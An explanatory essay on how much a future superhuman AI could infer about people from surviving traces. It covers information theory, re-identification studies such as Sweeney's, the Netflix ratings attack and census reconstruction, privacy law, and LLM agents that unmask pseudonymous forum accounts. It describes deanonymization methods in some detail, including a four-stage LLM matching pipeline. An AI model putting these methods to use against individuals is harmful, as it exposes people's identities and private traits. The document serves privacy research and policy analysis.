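# How much a future superhuman AI could reconstruct about people and events from today's traces

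## What would it mean to reconstruct the past from traces?

Reconstructing the past means working out what happened from the traces that remain. Historians do this with letters and account books, detectives with fingerprints, and geologists with layers of rock. Computer scientists do it when they work out whose names were removed from "anonymous" data. In all these fields, some questions go unanswered because the archive holds more paper than anyone will ever read, or because the one person who knew the answer died without writing it down. A better investigator could get through the archive but still couldn't question the person who died.

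It is often hard to tell which kind of obstacle one is facing. The difference starts to matter with the prospect of a superhuman AI. Here, that means a system that is better than any human expert at every step of inference but is still limited by physics and by the evidence that survives. Such a system would use the evidence that people are leaving now.

Alexander Chislenko (1996) raised this worry before the technology existed. In January 1996 he sent *Private traces in public places* to the cypherpunks, a mailing list of programmers and activists who wanted to defend privacy with cryptography. Search engines had begun to embarrass people by turning up their old Usenet posts. Chislenko thought the usual advice, to be more careful about what existing technology could find, missed the point because the search engines had not existed when those people wrote. He suggested that later machines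 might analyze faces in the background of crowd photographs, fingerprints in old books, and landfills, which might show where somebody drank a cup of Coke thirty years ago and who shared it. He ended by asking how anyone could know what they would be ashamed of in thirty years.

The novelist William Gibson (2003), in *The Road to Oceania*, warned diplomats, politicians and corporate leaders that "the future, eventually, will find you out". He went further in a later op-ed, excerpted by Boing Boing (2016), writing that "history, the long term, is transparency; it is the absence of secrets". He observed that historians will not allow the Iceman his privacy, and that they scan beneath the bitumen on an Egyptian priestess to find her tattoos. His claim can't be right as it stands, since many people's secrets died with them. Working out how much of it is right requires a few ideas from physics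 and information theory.

### Traces and possible pasts

A trace is anything in the present whose state depends on a past event and so carries information about it. In *Memory and entropy* (2020), the physicist Carlo Rovelli gives footprints, craters on the Moon, photographs, fossils and memories in brains as examples, then describes a simple model. Heavy balls fly around a closed room where pendulums hang almost still. If one pendulum is swinging widely, an observer can infer that a ball hit it recently. Friction then damps the swing until the pendulum hangs like the others, and an observer can no longer tell from looking at it that it was hit.

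According to Rovelli, traces form when two systems are mostly separate, one is hotter than the other (the balls have more energy to give than the pendulums), and the system that is hit returns slowly to equilibrium. The speed of that return determines how long the trace lasts. Wind levels a footprint on a beach within hours, while craters on the airless Moon last for billions of years.

Reading a trace means ruling out possible pasts. When an observer sees a pendulum swinging widely, for example, nearly all the histories in which nothing hit it become too improbable to consider. In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined the extreme case, an intellect that knew every position and every force in the universe and could calculate the past as easily as the future. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the mathematician Mike Steel point out in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* (2013) that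 deterministic laws are not sufficient for this, because two different pasts might lead to exactly the same present, just as a chessboard set up for a new game looks the same whoever won the last one. In that case, even perfect knowledge of the present would not reveal which past happened.

### Counting in bits

A bit is the amount of information that halves the number of equally likely possibilities. IPS's *Planet Earth's Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (2026) puts the number of people alive at 8.3 billion. Halving 8.6 billion 33 times leaves one, so identifying one living person takes just under 33 bits. A fact true of a fraction *p* of people supplies log₂(1/*p*) bits, so rarer facts supply more.

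The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, uses the example of ZIP code 40203 in Louisville, Kentucky, which had 452 residents in 2007. Learning that someone lives there narrows today's world population of 8.3 billion to 452 candidates, which provides about 24 bits of information. A birthday (day and month, without the year) adds another 8.5 bits and leaves 1.2 people on average. Sex adds one more bit, bringing the total to about 33.6, slightly more than the roughly 33 needed to single out one person among 8.3 billion. These three facts, none of them very secret, are therefore probably enough to identify one person, though two women in 40203 may share a birthday.

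The sum is valid because the three facts are independent. A star sign on its own gives 3.6 bits, but it adds nothing if the investigator already has the birthday. If the investigator knows only that the person was born in December, "Capricorn" adds 1.6 bits. An investigator who adds up overlapping clues as if they were independent will be far too sure of the answer.

### What analysis cannot add

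Most traces are noisier than a ZIP code. Mutual information measures how much a noisy trace can reveal, as the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are independent.

Take a yes-or-no fact, with both answers equally likely at the start, and a line of clerks who each copy it from the clerk before. Each gets it wrong one time in ten. The first copy carries 0.53 bits about the original, the fifth 0.08 and the tenth less than 0.01. Sober and Steel describe a broad class of processes that behave like this, in which the information linking present to past shrinks exponentially and approaches zero. (There are exceptions. A process that can get permanently stuck in one state or another may preserve some information about its beginnings forever.)

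Now put an analyst at the end of the line, whose conclusions depend on the event only by way of the traces. The data-processing inequality then holds:

*I*(event; conclusions) ≤ *I*(event; traces)

In words, the conclusions cannot carry more information about the event than the traces did. Yao Xie, in lecture slides for a course at Duke University, writes, "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference." That slightly overstates the result, since a better analysis will improve on a poor one that left information unused. The theorem limits how much any analysis can learn from the traces. It is a mathematical result about probability, so it applies equally to a superhuman AI and a graduate student.

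The limit on what can be recovered may still be much higher than it looks. A scholar who restores a damaged inscription from knowledge of a hundred similar ones is using those hundred as traces too, and a system that has read everything starts with more of them than any scholar does. Multiple copies also help. The inequality applies along a single chain, and Sober and Steel stress that older events are not always harder to recover, because a hundred living descendants may together provide more information about a remote ancestor than about a more recent one. If a hundred clerks had each copied the original directly, with the same one-in-ten error rate, a majority vote would almost certainly recover it.

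### Lost, scattered and locked

A fact about the past can stay unknown for three quite different reasons, and it is worth having a word for each.

A fact is lost when no surviving trace depends on it. In *The Future—and Past—of Privacy*, Irina Raicu answered Gibson in 2017 with an example from A. S. Byatt's novel *Possession*, in which modern scholars piece together the lives of two Victorian poets. Two people meet on a hot May day and neither ever mentions it, so the scholars never learn of the meeting and their careful conclusions are wrong. If no surviving trace depends on whether such a meeting took place, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero, and even a stronger AI could not work out whether it happened.

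People disagree about how much of the past is lost in this sense. The philosopher David Lewis held that later affairs usually overdetermine earlier ones, meaning that events leave many more traces than anyone needs to infer them. *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005) replies that investigators could still be unable to choose between rival accounts despite this abundance. In at least one famous case, people were wrong about what was lost. Philosophers used the colour of dinosaurs as a standard example of something nobody would ever know, but in 2010 palaeontologists inferred the colouring of one feathered species, *Sinosauropteryx*, from fossilised packets of pigment. The fossils had always contained this information, but earlier investigators didn't know that the shapes of the packets depended on colour. So an AI can't recover what is lost, but it may well show that people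 were wrong to call something lost.

A fact is scattered when traces of it survive but nobody has collected them or put them together. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) describes pairs of research literatures that never cite each other but, when read together, yield a finding that neither contains alone. Smalheiser adds the simpler case of an article that no living person has read. Scattered facts about a person can also be put together quickly. In a discussion under *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, a 2026 essay on what AI will do to expectations of privacy, one reader recalls a university game in which players hunted each other with toy weapons, and writes that finding his target took only effort. He learned her name at nine in the morning, found her subject on her Facebook page, and looked up that subject's timetable, which showed a compulsory lecture. By ten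 he was waiting as she came out of the lecture hall.

Effort is the obstacle that a stronger AI removes most completely, provided that it can get at the traces. The essay gives the example of police searching a whole city's phone records after a murder, which is absurd if officers must read them but much less so if a language model can do it for pennies. Chislenko's landfill is another example, though somebody would have to dig it up. Traces also decay, so a scattered fact is lost if nobody investigates it in time.

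A fact is locked when the available data determine the answer but working it out takes too much computation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because somebody with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are close to useless to anyone else. Xu and colleagues therefore define usable information, which measures how much the data improve the predictions of an observer who has only a limited set of methods. Decrypting the messages greatly increases the usable information but does not increase the mutual information. With no limit on the methods, the two quantities are the same.

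Whether a stronger AI could recover information that now takes too much computation to extract depends on why it takes so much. Sometimes the known method is just inefficient, and a better one would need less computation. In other cases, a better method may not exist. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short secret key into a long string of digits. If the generator is strong, no feasible algorithm can distinguish its output from random digits without the key. Cryptography relies on the conjecture that such generators exist. In his 2016 op-ed, Gibson assumed that the future would read today's encrypted secrets, but he rightly added "perhaps incorrectly".

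### Good guesses

Even with surviving traces and ample computing power, an AI can normally give only a probability that something happened. Suppose it searches the records of 100,000 people for the 100 who once worked as secret informants. Before it looks at any records, the probability that a given person was an informant is 0.1%. This starting probability is called the prior, and here it equals the base rate, which is the proportion of informants in the group.

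The AI flags 90 of the 100 informants, so its recall, the share of all true matches that it finds, is 90%. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900 people, which makes 999 innocent people. It therefore classifies about 99% of all 100,000 people correctly, but only about 8% of the 1,089 people it flags were informants. That 8% is its precision, the share of its claimed matches that are right. If nothing is known about a person except the flag, 8% is also the posterior, the probability that the person was an informant given the evidence.

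About 81 informants and 10 innocent people would also fail a second, independent test of the same quality. Flagging only people who fail both tests would raise precision sharply, to 89%, and lower recall slightly, to 81%. This is another example of combining independent clues, though a less tidy one.

Sober and Steel point out that strong evidence for one version of the past can still leave it less likely than the alternative. In their example, an observation is 48 times as probable if the past was one way as it is if the past was the other way. If the favoured version had a prior probability of 1%, evidence of that strength would raise it only to about 33%. Published tests can hide this problem by using unrealistic proportions. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* notes that a well-known experiment in guessing sexual orientation from dating photographs used equal numbers of gay and straight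 faces, unlike the general population.

To be certain about a past event, we would have to rule out every alternative, and hardly any claim about history meets that standard. A claim with a posterior probability of 89% is a good guess, which might be plenty for a historian choosing which file to open next but should not be enough to send anyone to prison.

A guess can also be good without relying on any trace of the event. Suppose 80% of the clerks in an office drank coffee at eleven. An AI that knows this can say that a particular clerk had coffee at eleven on a particular Tuesday in 1955, and such claims will be right 80% of the time. But the AI would have given the same answer if the clerk had drunk tea, so it has recovered nothing about that Tuesday. It has reconstructed a specific fact only if a different event would, at least probably, have led it to a different conclusion.

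A group's general patterns are much easier to recover than specific facts, because every member leaves traces of the patterns. A ledger of the office's coffee orders may survive even if no record remains of the clerk's own cup. Finzi and colleagues describe something similar in chaotic systems, where an observer with limited computing power cannot predict the exact state far ahead but can still learn how often the system visits each kind of state.

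## How few facts identify a person in data with the names removed?

Hospitals, phone companies and statistical offices hold records that researchers want. For decades, they usually deleted names, addresses and other direct identifiers before sharing these records, a step privacy researchers call de-identification. But the remaining facts still describe a person, and anyone who has a second list with names next to some of the same facts can match the two lists and put the names back.

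In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the medical records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, in a set of state data with the names removed. The data still gave each patient's ZIP code, date of birth and sex. She matched these to the voter list for Cambridge, where Weld lived, which gave the same three facts alongside names and cost her twenty dollars.

### ZIP code, birth date and sex

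Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated from the 1990 census that the three facts that identified Weld were likely to single out 87% of Americans, or 216 million of 248 million. The figure was 53% with the town in place of the ZIP code, and 18% with the county.

ZIP code, date of birth and sex could plausibly be enough to identify an American. According to *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, a ZIP code carries 13.8 bits of information on average, and a full date of birth carries 14.9, including 6.4 for the age. Sex adds about 1 bit, for a total of 29.7, and picking one person out of the US population takes between 28 and 29.

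Sweeney's 87% is nevertheless too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, redid the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. He didn't have enough detail about Sweeney's method to explain the gap, but he suspected it came from how the 1990 census had grouped its data.

Her paper suggests another reason. Sweeney divided the residents of each ZIP code into age bands and compared the size of each band with the number of possible combinations of sex and birth date. For people aged 25 to 34 there are 2 × 365 × 10 = 7,300 combinations, so if 7,300 or fewer of them lived in a ZIP code, she counted every one as unique. But some people share a combination. If 7,300 people were spread at random over 7,300 combinations, only about 37% would have one to themselves. Her rule also errs in the other direction, because it counts nobody as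 unique in a band that exceeds the limit. Golle's formula allows for shared birthdays. *How unique am I?*, a web page from Sweeney's laboratory, now describes her figure as "at most 87 percent".

Most of the identifying power comes from the exact birth date. When Golle replaced it with the year of birth, the share of people who were unique fell from 63% to 0.2%, and the median American under 50 became one of about 200 with the same ZIP code, sex and birth year. A 21-year-old man living at Camp Pendleton, a Marine base in California, shared all three with 4,099 others. If only those three facts about him survived, a superhuman AI could do no better than guess, with one chance in 4,100 of picking the right man.

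### Films and phone masts

Sweeney's work encouraged the idea that only a few columns in a table put privacy at risk. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered a million dollars for a better way to recommend films and published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers for contestants to use. It had removed all customer details, and it told people worried about privacy that they probably couldn't reliably find even their own ratings.

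Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, found that almost anyone could be identified in a file of film ratings with the names removed. Their algorithm scores every record in the file against what an attacker knows about a person's viewing. Obscure films count for more than blockbusters because fewer people have rated them. The algorithm returns a match only if the best record scores well above the second best, and otherwise reports that the person isn't in the file.

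Eight film ratings were enough to single out 99% of the Netflix subscribers' records, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68% of the records, two ratings were enough, with dates accurate to within three days. Identifying a record with no clues takes 19 bits of information, and for the remaining 32%, those two ratings left only about 3 bits to find. This works because hardly any two subscribers have rated similar lists of films. Netflix had said that it altered the data as a precaution, but when the researchers checked two acquaintances' records, they found at most 1 changed rating out of 306 for one and 5 out of 229 for the other.

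To attach names, an attacker needs ratings from another source. Narayanan and Shmatikov took the public ratings of a few dozen Internet Movie Database users and found two of them in the Netflix file. The sample was small because the site's terms restricted automated collection. The matches were extremely strong, with the best records scoring 28 and 15 standard deviations above the runners-up, but nobody confirmed them. The researchers could guess one user's politics and religion from his private ratings, though his public ratings had revealed neither.

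They also pointed out that this kind of exposure lasts. If someone links a subscriber's name to her old ratings, any new pseudonymous account where she discusses those films can also be traced to her.

Location data is just as distinctive. De Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013), in *Unique in the Crowd*, studied fifteen months of phone records for 1.5 million people, with each position known only to the hour and the nearest antenna. Four positions and their times were enough to single out 95% of the people. In *Unique in the shopping mall*, de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues studied the card payments of 1.1 million people and found that four purchases were enough to single out 90% of them.

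Critics replied that a million people is a small population. Khaled El Emam, who works on de-identifying health data, estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a file of some 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) tested his method in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, using data where they could check the answer. Two points singled out 86% of 200,000 people. From this, the method predicted that two points would single out 30% of a million people, but the real figure was about 70%. The prediction was too low because the method assumes that everyone who isn't unique matches exactly one other person, which makes uniqueness fall as fast as possible as the population grows.

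Their own estimate is that four points would single out 93% of 60 million people, but that number is less certain than it looks. The lower bound they could prove was 22%, which is still far above 1%, and when they varied their model's assumptions for a file of 20 million people, the estimate ranged from 43% to 100%.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers drew the four points from the phone records themselves. A real attacker has to get them from a named source, such as geotagged posts, and some of those points will be wrong or will fall at times when the phone recorded nothing. Attacks that match people by habit avoid some of this difficulty. *Expanding the attack surface* describes one that works on location and grocery data, and its accuracy also falls only slowly as the file gets bigger.

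### Is it the right person?

Netflix had published the records of only about one subscriber in eight. Some companies and statisticians argued that leaving people out in this way protects everyone. They reasoned that when a file covers only part of the population, a record that matches someone perfectly may belong to another person with the same details, so anyone can always deny that a record is theirs.

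Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, worked out how much that denial is worth. Their model learns from a sample how common each attribute is and which attributes tend to go together. It uses this to estimate *p*, the probability that a random person has a given combination. In a population of *n* people, the chance that someone with the combination is the only one is then

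(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

and the chance that a match is right is

[1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ] / *np*

The second number is higher than the first, because an attacker with two candidates still guesses right half the time.

Critics of Sweeney's demonstration pointed out that the medical records she matched to Governor Weld might have belonged to someone else. The Cambridge voter list had 54,805 names, far fewer than the city had residents, so an unregistered man might have shared Weld's details. The model gives a 58% chance that Weld was unique and a 77% chance that the match was right. If the medical records had also given his number of children, which was five, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%.

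Rocher and colleagues trained their model on 1% samples of US census data. When it rated a person more than 95% likely to be unique, it was wrong about 5% of the time. An attacker can therefore often tell which matches to trust, and the argument from deniability fails for the people in those matches. The paper's most quoted result is that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. This assumes that the attacker knows all 15 correctly, which is a lot to know about a stranger, although one data broker was selling files with 248 attributes for each household.

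### Bigger crowds

Every method of identification gets worse as the number of candidates grows, but researchers usually test on a few hundred or a few thousand people and have to guess how well the method would work on millions. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, found that a curve with two adjustable numbers fits 476 sets of results. One number is the average number of bits of information the method obtains about a person, and the other measures how unevenly those bits are distributed. If a method is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000, the curve predicts it will be right about 21% of the time among 10,000.

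The rule that 33 bits of information identify one person in the world holds only if everyone's facts are equally rare, and they never are. Even with an average of 40 bits, the model's predicted accuracy across the world's population ranges from 45% to 99%, depending on how unevenly the bits are spread among people. Forecasts based on the average alone had errors about eleven times as large as the model's.

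The forecasts differ widely between methods. Given one photograph of a person, Google's FaceNet, a face-recognition system of the mid-2010s, would pick the right person out of all 7.53 billion on Earth 62% of the time. A few of a browser's technical settings would identify 75% of 4 billion internet devices. A method that recognizes authors by their writing does about as well as FaceNet among 100 people, but becomes much less reliable somewhere between 100 and 1,000.

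These forecasts extrapolate far beyond the data. The face forecast applies results from a million faces to a population more than seven thousand times larger, and the writing forecast is based on a test with 500 authors. When Rocher and colleagues tested their curve on machine-learning methods by extrapolating a thousandfold, it was typically off by 23 percentage points. The curve also describes one fixed method, so a better method could outperform it. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, have since used language models to match accounts from the content of free text, which the Netflix type of attack could not use.

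### Working backwards from totals

If individual records are so hard to anonymize, the obvious alternative is to publish only totals. But totals can give away individuals too.

Imagine a firm with five employees that publishes a few figures about which of them have had treatment for depression. As a precaution, every figure covers at least three people. Everybody in the office already knows the following:

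| Employee | Woman | Night shift | Over 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | no | yes |
| Bea | yes | yes | yes |
| Cleo | yes | no | no |
| Dan | no | yes | yes |
| Eli | no | yes | no |

The firm reports that two of its five employees have had treatment. It also reports that one of the three women, two of the three night workers and two of the three over-50s have had it.

Each of the five employees either has or hasn't had treatment, which gives 32 possibilities, or 5 bits of uncertainty. The published total of two leaves 10. Only one of the two is a woman, so the other must be Dan or Eli, which leaves 6. Both work nights, and Bea is the only woman who does, so the woman is Bea and 2 possibilities remain. Both are over 50 and Eli isn't, so the man is Dan. The firm published only group figures, but they reveal to the whole office that Bea and Dan had treatment.

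If the firm had warned that each of those four totals might be off by one, 19 of the 32 possibilities would have fit, and the office would have learned very little. But organizations publish far more than four totals. In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (2003), the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how much error is needed to protect people as the number of totals grows.

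In the simplest version of the argument, the firm has *n* employees and publishes the number who had treatment in every possible group of them, each within *E* of the truth. An attacker looks for any list of names that fits every published total to within *E*. Some employees who had treatment may be missing from that list. The true total for that group is its full size, and the total according to the list is zero. Both are within *E* of the published figure, so the group can't contain more than 2*E* people. The same limit applies to employees wrongly included on the list, so the list is wrong about at most 4*E* people. In a firm of 10,000, even errors of up to 100 in every total would leave the attacker right about at least 96% of the staff.

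Dinur and Nissim's more practical attack uses totals for a manageable number of randomly chosen groups and a standard optimization method. It doesn't need a total for every possible group of the firm's 10,000 people, which nobody could publish, or a search through every possible list, which would take longer than the age of the universe. It gets nearly everyone's data right as long as the errors in the totals are well below the square root of *n*, which is 100 for this firm. Their result led to differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about whether any one person's data were used.

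### The census attacks itself

The US Census Bureau tested whether individual records could be reconstructed from its own published statistics. Its 2010 census counted 308.7 million people, and it published more than 150 billion statistics about them, many for single census blocks, which can have just one resident. To protect privacy, it mainly relied on swapping some households' records between areas. Years later, a team under John Abowd, then the bureau's chief scientist, treated the published tables as a set of equations and used software to find, for each block, a list of residents that satisfied them.

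The bureau announced its first results in 2019. It found that 46% of the reconstructed records exactly matched a confidential record on block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. The team then matched the reconstructed records with commercial databases to get names, and confirmed the identities of 52 million people, or 17% of the population.

In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022), Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that the experiment had no control group. They filled the blocks with imaginary people of random age and sex, and gave everyone on a block its most common race and ethnicity. They calculated that about 41% of these imaginary people would match a real resident, which would make the experiment's 46% match rate only slightly better than guessing.

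Ruggles and Van Riper were right about the headline figure. Abowd and colleagues' fuller account, *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023), reports a better test. In 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker could verify from the published tables alone that the reconstruction was perfect. For 3.4 million people in those blocks whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one on their block, an attacker could infer it with 95% accuracy. Ruggles and Van Riper's method of guessing would get all of these people wrong, so chance can't explain the result.

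People still disagree about how much this matters. The 3.4 million are about 1% of the population, and the attacker must already know each person's name, address, sex and age, and learns only their race and ethnicity. But a census depends on people believing that their answers are confidential, and the people exposed were those who stood out from their neighbours. The bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census.

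### What the law counts as anonymous

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data. Data count as anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by "means reasonably likely to be used". Under Recital 26, whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on the cost and time involved, the technology available when the data are processed, and technological developments.

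The EU Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that whether data is personal can depend on who holds it. In *EDPS v SRB*, the Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, but kept the key to the codes. The Court held that the comments were personal data for the Board but not necessarily for Deloitte, if Deloitte had no reasonable way to find out who had written them. The Board still had to tell people at the start that Deloitte might receive their comments. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR's definition of personal data.

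Under the privacy rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), an American hospital may treat records as de-identified once it has removed 18 kinds of identifier, provided it doesn't know of a way to identify people from what is left. The list includes names, phone numbers, full-face photographs, every date more exact than a year, and all but the first three digits of the ZIP code. (Alternatively, an expert can certify that the risk of identification is very small.) Removing the listed identifiers defeats Sweeney's original attack, because three digits of ZIP code, a year of birth and a sex add up to roughly 17 bits, which leaves a typical American among a few thousand others. But diagnoses aren't on the list, and Rocher and colleagues cite earlier work in which diagnosis codes, together with year of birth, sex and ethnicity, could single out patients in genetic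 studies.

A test based on present means of identification may not protect data that somebody will keep for decades. In 2007 the European regulators' joint working party advised that an organization planning to keep data for ten years should consider whether identification might become possible in the ninth. Farzanehfar and colleagues likewise read Recital 26 as covering future technology. The working party's advice is sensible for an organization that still controls its data and can restrict or delete them when circumstances change. It doesn't help much with a file that has already been published. If such a file stops being anonymous in 2040, the law may start to apply to everyone who holds a copy, but nobody will know who they all are.

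The ruling in *EDPS v SRB* makes the problem harder, because what a recipient can reasonably do is likely to change faster than the file's contents. Computers have been able to match two tables easily since the 1990s. The hard part is usually finding the scattered named facts to match against, and a system that did this easily would make many files identifiable even if nobody changed the records. Files in which people share all their attributes, like the young men at Camp Pendleton, would be safer for longer, but only until someone linked them to another fact.

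### How often does it happen?

People who defend de-identification say that all this describes what could happen, and that real attacks are rarer and less accurate. They have some evidence for this. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam et al., 2011) found only 14 published attacks, just two of them on data that had been de-identified to existing standards. One of those two was on health records, and it correctly identified about 1 person in 7,500.

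Measured success rates also tend to fall short of theoretical ones. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) describes Sweeney's later attempt to name volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, which publishes people's DNA and health details. Of 1,130 profiles, about 579 gave a ZIP code, birth date and sex. Her team named 241 of these, or 42%. Golle's figure would suggest 63%, and the gap is presumably because voter lists and public records leave many people out. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were correct, allowing for nicknames. An attempt to match face photographs to genomes did worse, and *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images* describes the average risk as "low in practice".

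A count of published attacks is a poor guide to the total because it leaves out attacks by people such as blackmailers, who don't publish theirs. It is also of little use for judging data that fall short of de-identification standards, as plenty do. In 2016 journalists identified politicians in a supposedly anonymous file of three million Germans' web browsing, and could see their medical information and sexual preferences. The same year, Australia's health department published the de-identified medical records of a tenth of the population, and researchers broke the protection within six weeks.

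Rocher and colleagues warn that a method that is right only 5% of the time still identifies some people, and that an attacker may be able to tell which ones. Low success rates are best read as a measure of what attackers have managed so far with the named data they could easily get. In the Personal Genome Project, 338 of the 579 people were not identified, some perhaps only because they weren't registered to vote.

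## Can an AI tell who is behind an anonymous account or an unsigned text?

Many people write online under a lasting pseudonym. Over ten years, they may mention their job, town, children and illnesses, and often they stay anonymous only because nobody has bothered to put these facts together. Privacy researchers call this protection practical obscurity. Anyone can get the facts, but finding and combining them takes too much work. Other texts carry no name, such as leaked memos, complaints about employers and most peer reviews of scientific papers.

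An investigator can identify a text's author by looking up facts the author reveals, such as a city and a profession, or by comparing the writing style with that of signed texts. Language models have become much better at both methods, and the strongest models combine them.

### Facts that people let slip

The attack on Netflix's film ratings needed two tables with matching columns. Forum posts have no columns to match, so until recently a person had to read them. Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could do the reading and searching without human help.

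Researchers tested whether AI could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion forum popular with programmers. These users had linked to their LinkedIn pages in their profiles, so the researchers already knew who they were. A language model summarized each user's posts and removed the names, links and usernames that would have identified them. An AI agent then searched the web for a person who matched the summary. It correctly identified 226 of the 338 users (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

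The researchers also tested the agent on people whose identities someone had tried to hide. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after redacting parts of them for privacy. The researchers ran the agent on the interviews with the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It offered 11 names. Two conflicted with something in the interview, and the researchers judged the other nine to be correct, though there is no answer key to confirm this. Li (2026) had earlier identified six scientists from 24 of the same interviews. These scientists were probably among the easier people to find, because describing an unusual project comes close to describing a published paper.

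The steps taken by an agent with a search engine are hard to study separately, so for their larger tests Lermen and colleagues split the job into four stages: extract, search, reason and calibrate. In the first, a model reads a person's posts and summarizes whatever might help identify them, such as interests, places, jobs and turns of phrase. In the second, software converts each summary into a long list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. Comparing these lists takes little computation and narrows tens of thousands of candidates to a shortlist of 15 or 100. In the third, a model reads the shortlist and reasons about which candidate, if any, is the same person.

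The last stage gives each match a confidence score so that the attacker can ignore the doubtful ones. With a higher threshold, the attack makes fewer wrong matches (higher precision) but misses more people (lower recall).

In one test, the researchers looked for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. They set the threshold so that 99% of the claimed matches were right. An updated version of the Netflix attack, which compared details such as cities, employers and programming languages, found 0.1% of the people. The extract and search stages alone found 4.4%. Adding the reasoning stage raised this to 45.1%, so most of the improvement came from reading the shortlist carefully, which a patient human could have done for one account but not for a thousand.

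The same approach did much worse on film forums. The researchers took 9,781 people who had posted both in Reddit's main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. They treated each person's posts in the main forum and in the smaller ones as separate accounts, and kept only the opinions about films. At 99% precision, the attack linked only 2.8% of the people, while the Netflix method linked none.

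Picking one person out of 9,781 takes about 13 bits of information. But 48% of these people had mentioned only one film in both places, and if one user in a hundred discusses that film, a match on it supplies only 6.6 bits, which leaves about a hundred candidates. A distinctive opinion about the film may narrow that down further, but many people just say they liked it. The attack identified 48% of people who had mentioned ten or more of the same films in both places, at a slightly lower precision of 90%, compared with 3% of those who had mentioned only one.

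People who change accounts are easier to follow if they keep talking about their lives. In a third test, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' histories in two, with a one-year gap between the halves, as if each user had abandoned one account and later opened another. They tried to match 5,000 earlier halves with the right later halves in a pool of 10,000. The attack linked about a third of them at 99% precision, while the Netflix method linked almost none.

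### When the right person may not be in the pool

Ten thousand candidates is a small pool by internet standards. In the LinkedIn test, increasing the pool from 1,000 accounts to 89,000 reduced recall only modestly, from 68% to 55% at 90% precision. The researchers extrapolated from these results and estimated that the attack would still find 27% of people among 100 million candidates. For the divided Reddit histories, they estimated 35% among a million. Both estimates call for some caution. The researchers describe the Reddit one as coarse, and the LinkedIn one extrapolates slightly more than a thousandfold, a range over which Rocher and colleagues' forecasts were often far off.

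A bigger problem is that these tests guaranteed that the right person was somewhere in the pool. In practice, the owner of an account may have no LinkedIn page at all. Suppose that a share *π* of the accounts have a true match in the pool. Of these, the attack matches a share *r* correctly and a share *w* to the wrong person. Of the accounts with no true match, it matches a share *f* to somebody anyway. Then

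precision = *πr* / [*πr* + *πw* + (1 − *π*)*f*]

As *π* shrinks, the false matches in the last term come to far outnumber the correct ones, just as innocent people outnumbered the rare informants in the earlier search. An attacker can compensate by requiring more confidence, which reduces *f* but also *r*.

Lermen and colleagues added 5,000 Reddit histories that had no match and used the formula to calculate how their attack would perform at different values of *π*. They report that a simpler version of the attack would find at least 9% of the true matches at 90% precision, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match.

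Their test was too small to establish this. At those odds, 90% precision allows only about one false match per million accounts without a counterpart. A single false match among the 5,000 would have been 200 times that rate, so the figure must come from a threshold that happened to produce none. But a true rate of 6 in 10,000 could also produce no false matches in 5,000, and at that rate fewer than 2% of the attack's matches would be right. The test does show that some people can be identified with very few mistakes, but an attacker can't use it to judge how far to trust a match when almost nobody in the search has a counterpart.

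The test accounts were also easier to identify than most real ones, as the researchers acknowledge. Somebody who links a forum account to their LinkedIn page isn't trying very hard to hide, and may have posted more freely because of it. Two halves of one account also resemble each other more than a person's official account resembles their secret one. Recall is therefore likely to be lower for people who work to stay anonymous.

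The names the attack returns could often be wrong even if wrong guesses are no more common on real accounts, as Lermen and colleagues expect. In the LinkedIn test, 45% recall at 99% precision means that about one search in 220 produced a wrong name. If the attack made mistakes just as often on more careful people but correctly matched only 0.5% of them, about half of the names it returned would be wrong. So their conclusion that a returned name is likely to be right in any setting doesn't follow.

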